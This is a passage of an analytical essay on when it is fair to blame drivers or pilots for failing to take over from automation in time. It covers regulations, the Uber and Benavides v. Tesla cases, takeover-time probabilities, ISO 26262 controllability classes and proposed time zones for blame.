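Canada, the Netherlands, the UK and a European road-safety group proposed guidance to define readiness, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance divides the area relevant to driving into zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instruments. Depending on the system and the situation, it may be appropriate for the user to have looked at one zone or several. The working group accepted the proposal. Checking where the user has looked comes closer to measuring situation awareness than checking for a hand on the wheel.

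In draft guidance, the European Commission advises manufacturers to test people who reflect the range of skills and behaviour among likely users, not only engineers, and encourages them to explain how they chose the number of participants. Certification tests of autopilots have lacked this kind of evidence and have long relied on a rule of thumb of about 4 seconds.

The United States belongs to the treaty behind the global technical regulation but does not have to adopt the regulation unchanged. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, describes a process in which each country tries to incorporate all or part of the text and explains why if it cannot. NHTSA is also pursuing its own framework, announced in April 2025, which aims to prioritise safety and remove regulatory barriers.

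The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that comparing a system with a "competent and careful human driver" is not enough without objective criteria. It wanted independent experts to assess safety cases, because a manufacturer could otherwise declare its own system safe. It also proposed requiring crash reports to state whether the system had requested a takeover or begun to stop the car, which would directly help courts.

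China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a Level 3 driver fails to take over, the car must bring itself to a safe state and be able to change lanes to do so. Like the UN rules, the standard does not make safety depend entirely on the driver's response.

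### Widen and Koopman's liability rules

Vehicle standards determine how a car must behave, but not who pays or goes to prison after a crash. In JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman point out that even if a carmaker designs a Level 3 system to let people read, a US court could still hold someone who was reading criminally responsible for what the car does. The position in Europe is also unsettled. In *Regulating Driving Automation in the European Union* (2023), Gless and Ligeti note that the EU's proposals on automated driving and AI had not yet dealt with criminal liability.

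Widen and Koopman propose to fill the gap for civil claims with a legal fiction called the Computer Driver. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, they explain that a jury could find the Computer Driver negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired person would have in similar circumstances. A victim could prove negligence by showing, for example, that the car ran a red light, without having to find the flaw in the software.

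The manufacturer might reply that the person in the driving seat should have stepped in. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, therefore want a state law that specifies when that person is guilty of contributory negligence, meaning a share of the fault. They distinguish four modes:

- In conventional mode, a person drives.
- In supervisory mode, the computer drives and a person watches, as at Level 2.
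- In autonomous mode, nobody has to watch the road.
- Testing mode covers vehicles that are still under development.

Transition rules establish whether the computer or the person has the main responsibility at each moment. Widen and Koopman argue that without clear rules, manufacturers could defend themselves against claims by pointing to how complex the interaction between driver and car is. They also want to prevent supervisors from being blamed for a machine's mistakes. Their scheme therefore requires effective driver monitoring, and requires people to intervene only when it is reasonable to think they would know they should.

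The hardest question is who is liable just after a takeover request. In their JURIST article, Widen and Koopman discuss a grace period during which the driver would not be liable, using the 10 seconds in Regulation 157 as an example. They note that no US state had adopted that standard, so a driver in the US might be liable for a crash 1 second after the request.

They also doubt that 10 seconds would always be enough. A car might request a takeover after putting the driver in a position that nobody could recover from, such as sliding on an icy bend. If the grace period ran out before the crash, a fixed rule would expose the driver to liability for something that no reasonable driver could have prevented.

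A fixed period can also be too generous. Suppose a driver looks up 2 seconds after the request, watches a stopped lorry approach for 7 seconds and does nothing. Immunity for the full 10 seconds would protect this driver, who had ample time to recognise the danger and brake. A duty to intervene once the need is obvious would end that protection, but it would bring back some of the uncertainty the fixed period was meant to remove.

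The rule also has to cover people who respond early. If a 10-second grace period ends as soon as the driver takes the wheel, a driver who takes over after 3 seconds loses 7 seconds of protection that a driver who waits would keep. Drivers would then have a legal reason to wait. One solution is for the law to presume that the driver was not negligent for the full 10 seconds, even after taking the wheel. The other side could rebut that presumption with evidence of what the driver saw and did.

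### Older allowances for sudden danger

Courts in many US states recognise a sudden emergency doctrine that predates automated driving. Someone who faces an unexpected danger with little or no time to think need only act as a reasonable person would in the same emergency. A driver who swerves the wrong way may therefore escape liability, even if a better choice is obvious afterwards.

The doctrine does not protect people who created the emergency or should have expected it. In *Caristo v. Sanzone* (2001), a driver slid on ice down a hill and through a stop sign. New York's highest court held that the trial judge should not have instructed the jury on sudden emergencies, because the driver knew about the freezing weather. Some states have abandoned the separate instruction. Colorado's Supreme Court did so in *Bedor v. Johnson* (2013), partly because the ordinary test of reasonable care already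 accounts for the circumstances.

German courts have a similar idea called the *Schrecksekunde*, or "second of fright". They normally expect a driver to react to a hazard within about a second. If a danger was both unforeseeable and not the driver's fault, they may allow extra time for the shock. They may also excuse a wrong response when the driver had no time for calm thought. They make no such allowance for a driver who should have been prepared, for instance near children playing by the road.

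The courts' allowance of an extra second is plausible given the delay airline pilots showed when a stall surprised them. But the courts developed it for people who were already driving, so it covers only surprise, not the several seconds a driver needs to rebuild awareness after watching a film.

Under both doctrines, it is hard to decide what counts as unexpected in automated driving. A Level 2 driver has agreed to watch for failures, and the manual says they happen, so a court could treat almost any failure as foreseeable. Yet drivers learn from using the automation to expect that nothing will go wrong. To apply either doctrine fairly, a court would ask whether the particular driver had good reason to expect that kind of failure. The San Antonio driver could point to what the manual left out about stationary vehicles, but he would still have to explain why he was looking at a screen.

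### The Uber test driver

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. JURIST notes that Uber classed the system as Level 4, meaning the finished product would need no human intervention. But during testing the safety driver had to watch the road and intervene when needed, like a Level 2 driver.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). A firm stop from that speed has to begin 1.6 seconds before impact, which left up to 4 seconds to notice her and reach the brake. A driver may have had less time, since radar can detect someone in the dark before a driver can see them. Tempe police estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped about 13 metres short of her.

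The car gave its first alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. If that alert had been the first cue, nobody could have blamed the driver for failing to respond. But she was looking down until about 1 second before the collision, and the case against her depended on the seconds before she looked up, when there was already something to see.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They later charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation. The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for weak oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

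Widen and Koopman compare the case with one in California, where a Tesla owner pleaded no contest over deaths that occurred while Autopilot was on. They argue that prosecutors in both cases ignored complacency as an excuse when they decided to bring charges, although complacency may have helped the drivers avoid prison. Neither conviction establishes how much time is enough, because both resulted from pleas, so no jury had to decide whether an ordinary supervisor would have reacted in time.

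### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury divided the blame in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, a man driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which kept the cruise control from braking. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of the road at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend.

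In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The driver had already settled with the families.

The jury did not have to state how many seconds the driver had or needed. The families argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much, and this argument did not depend on the driver having too little time. To stop from 62 mph, he would have had to start braking firmly about 2.3 seconds before impact, and the signs and flashing light gave an attentive driver reason to slow down well before that.

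The driver received most of the blame, as the experiments on public attitudes would predict, but Tesla received some too, because the verdict treated both his looking away and the car's design as causes of the crash. The verdict is less useful as a guide to cases where an attentive driver runs out of time. The driver's share might then be zero, and a court would have to decide whether the manufacturer should have provided an earlier warning.

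## Below what available time does blame stop being fair?

No single number of seconds separates fair blame from unfair blame. After a takeover request, 3 seconds is too short for almost anyone, while 10 seconds is enough for most drivers who only have to brake or steer around something obvious. Between those times, some careful drivers succeed and others fail, so failing is weak evidence of carelessness.

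### The chance of success

The chance of success within an available time *W* is:

*P*(takeover time + manoeuvre time ≤ *W*)

The manoeuvre time is how long the braking or steering takes to have an effect. The probability covers only drivers who are doing what was asked of them. At Level 2 that means watching the road, and at Level 3 it means staying available to respond, though they may be reading. Including drivers who had fallen asleep would make the task look harder than it is and help to excuse everyone else.

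The following example is an illustration, not a finding. In an experiment led by Körber (2016), young drivers with no other task took 3.52 seconds on average to take over in dense traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds, according to the review by Liang and colleagues. Suppose the times follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow drivers, and the manoeuvre always takes 2 seconds. The curve has two parameters:

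*σ*² = ln(1 + (1.17/3.52)²) = 0.105, so *σ* = 0.324

*μ* = ln 3.52 − *σ*²/2 = 1.206

The chance of success is then Φ((ln(*W* − 2) − *μ*)/*σ*), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. When *W* is 7 seconds, that value is (1.609 − 1.206)/0.324 = 1.24, so the chance of success is 89 per cent.

| Available time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 s | 6% |
| 5 s | 37% |
| 6 s | 71% |
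| 7 s | 89% |
| 8 s | 96% |
| 10 s | over 99% |

The chance rises from 6 to 71 per cent within 2 seconds. An investigator who is wrong by 1 second about when an obstacle became recognisable could therefore reach the wrong verdict.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed duration of the manoeuvre. Körber's drivers were travelling at 120 km/h, and a firm stop from that speed has to begin 2.8 seconds before impact. If the manoeuvre takes 2.8 seconds instead of 2, the chance of success with 7 seconds available falls from 89 to 77 per cent. In another experiment in the review, led by Li (2021), drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking over to keep collisions below a rate that the researchers had set. If the manoeuvre took 4 seconds, the chance of success with 7 seconds available would be 37 per cent.

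Slow drivers may be more common than the example assumes. In the example, the mean takeover time is 1.05 times the median, but Zhang and colleagues found a ratio of about 1.12 in the studies that reported both. With the same mean and the larger ratio, about 1 driver in 40 would fail to take over within 10 seconds, instead of 1 in 290.

Drivers often make their first input before they understand the traffic. If the only safe response is to change lanes, the driver must also check whether the next lane is free. If that takes another 3 seconds, the whole curve shifts right by that amount, and a driver needs 10 seconds to have the 89 per cent chance that 7 seconds gave before. The real shift may be smaller, because some drivers check the mirror while still reaching for the wheel.

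Time pressure moves the curve the other way. Körber's drivers had 7 seconds, so the figures for 4 and 5 seconds hold only if people would be no faster with less time. In Gold's experiment, drivers with 5 seconds acted 27 per cent sooner than drivers with 7. If Körber's drivers had sped up by the same proportion, their chance of success at 5 seconds would have been 74 per cent, twice the figure in the table. But some of those hurried responses would have been bad, and the formula counts only whether a response came in time.

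Each available time therefore needs its own data. To find out how many people can avoid a collision in 4 seconds, researchers have to give careful drivers 4 seconds and count the collisions, including those of drivers who never respond.

### What a failure shows about fault

A low chance of success also makes it hard to tell who was at fault. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have 7 seconds to take over, and 20 per cent of them are careless. If 60 per cent of the careless drivers and 11 per cent of the careful ones fail, then 120 careless drivers and 88 careful ones fail. A driver who fails therefore has a 58 per cent chance of being careless (120 out of 208).

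With 4 seconds to take over, almost every driver fails. If 99 per cent of careless drivers and 94 per cent of careful drivers fail, a failure raises the chance that the driver was careless only from 20 to 21 per cent. The table also includes a case with 10 seconds. The failure rates for careful drivers come from the curve above, and those for careless drivers are invented.

| Available time | Careless drivers who fail | Careful drivers who fail | Chance that a driver who fails was careless | Chance that carelessness made the difference |
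|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 99% | 94% | 21% | 1% |
| 7 s | 60% | 11% | 58% | 47% |
| 10 s | 20% | 0.35% | 93% | 92% |

The last column allows for careless drivers who would have failed anyway. At 7 seconds, 22 of the 200 careless drivers (11 per cent) would have failed even if they had been careful, so care would have prevented 98 of the 208 failures. At 4 seconds, care would have prevented only about 1 failure in 100, so even when a driver was certainly careless, the carelessness probably did not cause the crash.

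These results depend on how common carelessness is. If only 5 per cent of drivers were careless, the chance that a driver who failed with 7 seconds available had been careless would be 22 per cent instead of 58. Nobody knows the true share of careless drivers for most systems, and it probably rises as drivers get used to the automation.

Blaming everyone who fails when given 7 seconds would also mean blaming 88 careful people out of every 1,000 drivers. A failure at 7 seconds is a good reason to check the camera footage, which can show whether the driver was watching, but it is not enough to blame a particular driver without such evidence.

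### What success rate makes a demand fair?

Engineers face a similar question when they decide how far a design may rely on the driver. ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, rates each hazard partly by its controllability. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) describes controllability as how likely drivers are to avoid the harm by reacting in time. The four classes range from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

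For class C1, more than 99 per cent of average drivers or other road users must usually be able to control the hazard, according to *Safety requirements for Steer-by-Wire-Steering Systems* (2022), a study by the German engineering company fka. The study gives 85 per cent for C2, but *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, an article in the trade magazine Electronic Design, quotes 90 per cent from the 2011 edition of the standard. *Agonising Over ASILS* (Ellims and Monkhouse, 2018) also puts the boundary between C2 and C3 at 90 per cent. On the illustrative curve, a takeover with 10 seconds available would be in C1 and one with 6 seconds in C3. A takeover with 7 seconds would be in C2 if the boundary is 85 per cent and in C3 if it is 90 per cent.

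The lower figure suits the test fka used. Like Wiggerich's, that test requires at least 20 drivers, all of whom must succeed. If the true success rate were 90 per cent, 20 drivers in a row would succeed 12 per cent of the time, three times as often as at 85 per cent, so passing the test is much weaker evidence that the rate is above 90 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that more than 99 per cent of drivers succeed would take about 300 drivers with no failures. The experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined had about 35 participants each, so hardly any of them could show that nearly everyone succeeds.

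Electronic Design notes that the standard does not specify which drivers the 90 per cent refers to, or what "usually" means. If "usually" means more than half the time, a hazard could meet the standard even if drivers overall avoid harm only 45 per cent of the time (90 per cent of drivers, each succeeding about half the time).

Controllability classes determine how much safety work the manufacturer must do, not whether the driver is to blame. When a fault could kill people in a common driving situation, a C1 rating leads to safety level B and a C3 rating to level D, the strictest. A manufacturer that rates a fault C3 has accepted that it cannot rely on drivers to control it, so it would contradict itself if it argued after a crash that any competent driver would have coped.

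The classes also assume a driver who is ready to act. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes this person as an average driver in suitable condition with standard training. In a study for NHTSA, researchers rated five hazards of automated lane centring, which keeps a car in its lane, with and without an engaged driver. With an engaged Level 2 driver, four hazards were level B and one was level D. When the design let the driver become disengaged, all five were level D. The researchers treated disengagement as foreseeable misuse, so the manufacturer may have to design for drivers who look away, even if those drivers are wrong to do so.

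Road designers use percentiles too. The standard American highway design guide allows 2.5 seconds for a driver to notice an obstacle and start braking, which covers about 90 per cent of drivers. It assumes gentle braking, at 3.4 metres per second squared. At 100 km/h, a driver must therefore see an obstacle at least 2.5 + 27.8/(2 × 3.4) = 6.6 seconds ahead to stop in time. This is a useful comparison for silent failures because it is roughly the time engineers think a driver needs when nothing is wrong with the car.

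Neither percentage is directly suitable as a standard for blame. A road designer can provide for 90 per cent of drivers without implying that the other 10 per cent are at fault. If a court or the public used the same figure to judge fault, one careful driver in ten would fail. Blaming a driver therefore requires a higher success rate than road design does, or further evidence about that driver.

In the invented figures for 7 seconds, 20 per cent of drivers are careless and 60 per cent of those fail. A driver who fails is then more likely to be careless than careful if fewer than 15 per cent of careful drivers fail, and we can be 90 per cent sure of carelessness if fewer than 1.7 per cent do. The success rate among careful drivers that makes a demand fair would therefore lie between 85 and 98 per cent, depending on how serious it would be to blame the wrong person. A conviction needs more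 certainty than mild criticism from a passenger, so it needs a higher success rate.

### A fixed line or a sliding scale?

A fixed cutoff time for blame lets people know in advance what others expect of them, but drivers just above and just below it are blamed very differently, although their tasks were almost equally hard. A fixed transition period in law has the same advantage and drawback.

On a sliding scale, blame would increase with the available time. Coates and Swenson give this idea some support, citing Erin Kelly's view that people are excused when it is unreasonable to demand that they comply with a moral principle. They suggest that if demands can be more or less reasonable, responsibility probably comes in degrees too. By this reasoning, someone who fails to brake with 12 seconds available is more to blame than someone who fails with 7, because it was more reasonable to demand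 that they brake in time.

A sliding scale of blame can go wrong if it treats uncertainty about fault as partial fault. Suppose half of the drivers who crash after getting a certain amount of time to take over were careless and half were careful. Giving each driver half the usual blame would be too lenient on the careless ones and unfair to the careful ones, who deserve none. It would be better to look for more evidence about each driver.

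The most plausible answer combines a threshold with a sliding scale. Below the threshold, only an earlier fault, such as speeding or looking away, can justify blame. Above it, a driver with no other excuse is more to blame the easier the task was. At some point extra time stops mattering, since a driver who watches a lorry approach for 20 seconds is hardly more to blame than one who watches for 15.

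### The average person or this person?

The same success rate can describe very different groups of drivers. If 71 per cent of drivers succeed with 6 seconds available, every driver might succeed on 71 per cent of occasions, or 71 per cent of them might always succeed and the rest never. A driver who fails in the first group had a good chance and was unlucky or made a slip, while a driver who fails in the second never had a chance. Real drivers seem to be a mixture, since responses in the steering experiment by Mole and colleagues varied a great deal both within and between individuals.

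Judging everyone by the average person's ability is unfair to people who are slower through no fault of their own. A careful driver who always needs 5 seconds to take over cannot take over and complete a 2-second manoeuvre within 6 seconds, even though most people can.

Judging people only by their own ability can excuse slowness that comes from neglect, since a driver who has stopped paying attention needs longer to respond. A fair standard is how quickly the same driver would have responded if they had been doing what was asked. This allows for age or inexperience, but not for choosing to watch a film at Level 2.

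It is hard to know what an individual could have done, because a crash gives only one response time. The average careful person is a sensible starting point, and evidence about the individual can make the judgment stricter or more lenient. A professional test driver can fairly be held to a stricter standard, because quick intervention is part of the job. How to treat tiredness is less clear, because it depends on the cause. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment with a 5-second time budget in which fatigued drivers took over less well than alert ones and were more likely to crash. Fatigue caused by an hour of monitoring is part of the task, and an average careful person would suffer from it too, but setting out after a sleepless night is an earlier fault.

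### Three zones

The available time is too short for nearly anyone if fewer than about 1 in 20 people doing what was asked would succeed, ample if at least 19 in 20 would have enough time to succeed, and contested in between. The ranges in the table are rough judgments based on the measured times and the assumptions explained below, and no experiment has established them as limits.

| Situation | Too short for nearly anyone | Contested | Ample |
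|---|---|---|---|
| Warned driver who only has to brake or steer simply | under 3 s | 3–10 s | over 10 s |
| Warned driver who has to understand the surrounding traffic | under 5 s | 5–15 s | over 15 s |
| Silent steering failure, attentive driver | under 1 s | 1–6 s | over 6 s |
| Silent failure to brake for a stopped vehicle at 100 km/h, attentive driver | under 3 s | 3–7 s | over 7 s |
| Pilot facing an obvious fault with a simple remedy | under 3 s | 3–10 s | over 10 s |
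| Pilot facing a fault that needs diagnosis | under 10 s | 10 s to several minutes | no clear limit |

#### Warned drivers

On the illustrative curve, the contested zone for warned drivers runs from 4.0 to 7.7 seconds. The table widens it to 3 to 10 seconds. The lower limit is 3 because people act faster when they have less time. The upper limit is 10 because a Level 3 driver may be holding a phone or playing a game, whereas Körber's drivers had no other task. In the study by Kuehn and colleagues, 90 per cent of drivers who had been playing Tetris had switched off the automation within 7 to 8 seconds. Adding 2 seconds for the manoeuvre gives 9 to 10. Those drivers were in no hurry, so a somewhat larger share could probably finish within that time in an emergency. Liang and colleagues note that Mercedes-Benz already gives drivers 10 seconds to resume control.

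The second row covers takeovers in which braking in the lane is not safe. Drivers need about 3 seconds to see which lanes the other cars are in, and 7 to 12 seconds to form a reasonable picture of motorway traffic. Adding 2 seconds for the manoeuvre and a small margin gives limits of 5 and 15 seconds. These limits are less certain than those in the first row because they rely on a few simulator and video experiments.

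#### Silent failures

For silent failures, the available time starts when an attentive driver could first notice the problem. The best real-road evidence on steering failures comes from *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues. On a motorway in Phoenix, Arizona, a safety driver in the passenger seat made the car drift towards the hard shoulder, once with an urgent warning and later without one. The 18 drivers whose videos the researchers could analyse started to steer after 0.42 to 1.44 seconds, and all of them kept control. They were slower without the warning, even though the silent drift always came second, after they had practised.

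These drivers were attentive, because the safety driver triggered a drift only when they were watching the road. Several crossed the lane marking with one wheel, which was harmless only because the hard shoulder was empty. The safety driver also had to steady the car after some of the stronger reactions. Eight of the 18 said afterwards that the system, not the driver, was responsible for driving, but they too reacted quickly. So a mistaken belief about responsibility does not always slow a driver's reaction, at least when the car is visibly leaving its lane.

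The lower limit of 1 second is for drivers with their hands off the wheel. Even the fastest driver in Phoenix would have needed about 1.1 seconds in total, including the 0.65 seconds that Paula's drivers took to turn the wheel far enough. Drivers who are already holding the wheel may be quicker. When Ellims and Monkhouse made a motor in one wheel pull a test car sideways, the driver in one recorded run began to correct after 0.2 seconds and had finished by about 0.5 seconds. They attribute this speed to people having learned to steer against gusts of wind and puddles. In another test of 61 drivers on a closed track, hand position significantly affected how well they recovered from unexpected steering errors, according to *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving*.

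The upper limit of 6 seconds allows for slow drifts and for surprise. Mole and colleagues' model predicts that drivers who expect a failure will respond after 3.5 seconds if the car would leave its lane in 6. If surprise adds another second, they have 1.5 seconds left to correct the steering, more than twice what Paula's drivers needed.

For a stopped vehicle, the limits assume a speed of 100 km/h and a clear view. The driver has to start braking firmly at least 2.3 seconds before the car would hit, so a driver with 3 seconds has only 0.7 seconds to recognise the danger and reach the brake. The upper limit is the 6.6 seconds that road designers use, rounded up to 7. Both limits rise with speed. The driver in the Philadelphia crash had about 5 seconds, which is in the contested zone between the two limits. At the posted speed limit, the driver would have had 7.9 seconds, which would have been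 ample.

Some drivers fail even with ample time. Three of Wiggerich's 20 Autopilot drivers hit a target that had been visible for at least 10 seconds. More time would probably not have helped drivers who were waiting for the car to act. With more than 7 seconds, a driver can no longer use lack of time as an excuse, but may still have one if it was reasonable to expect the car to brake.

#### Pilots

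The first row for pilots covers a trained pilot who has enough height to recover and faces a fault that one obvious action will fix, such as a violent roll. In Beringer and Harris's experiment, half the pilots responded to such a roll within about 3 seconds and all of them within 5. The upper limit of 10 seconds is the sum of those 5 seconds, 2 seconds for surprise (the delay in Landman's stall experiment), and 3 seconds to bring the aircraft back under control.

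If the pilot has to work out what is wrong, the time available is by itself a poor guide to whether blame is fair. One pilot took more than 4 minutes to trace a problem to a faulty attitude indicator, and the Lion Air crew did not find the right response in 6 minutes. No time limit would reliably mark the point above which blame is fair, because a pilot can have minutes and still lack the information needed to choose the right action.

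Boeing's assumption of 4 seconds would be contested even for an obvious fault with a simple remedy. For a fault that came with several misleading warnings, 4 seconds was too short for nearly anyone to diagnose the problem, so it would be unfair to blame a pilot for not doing so.
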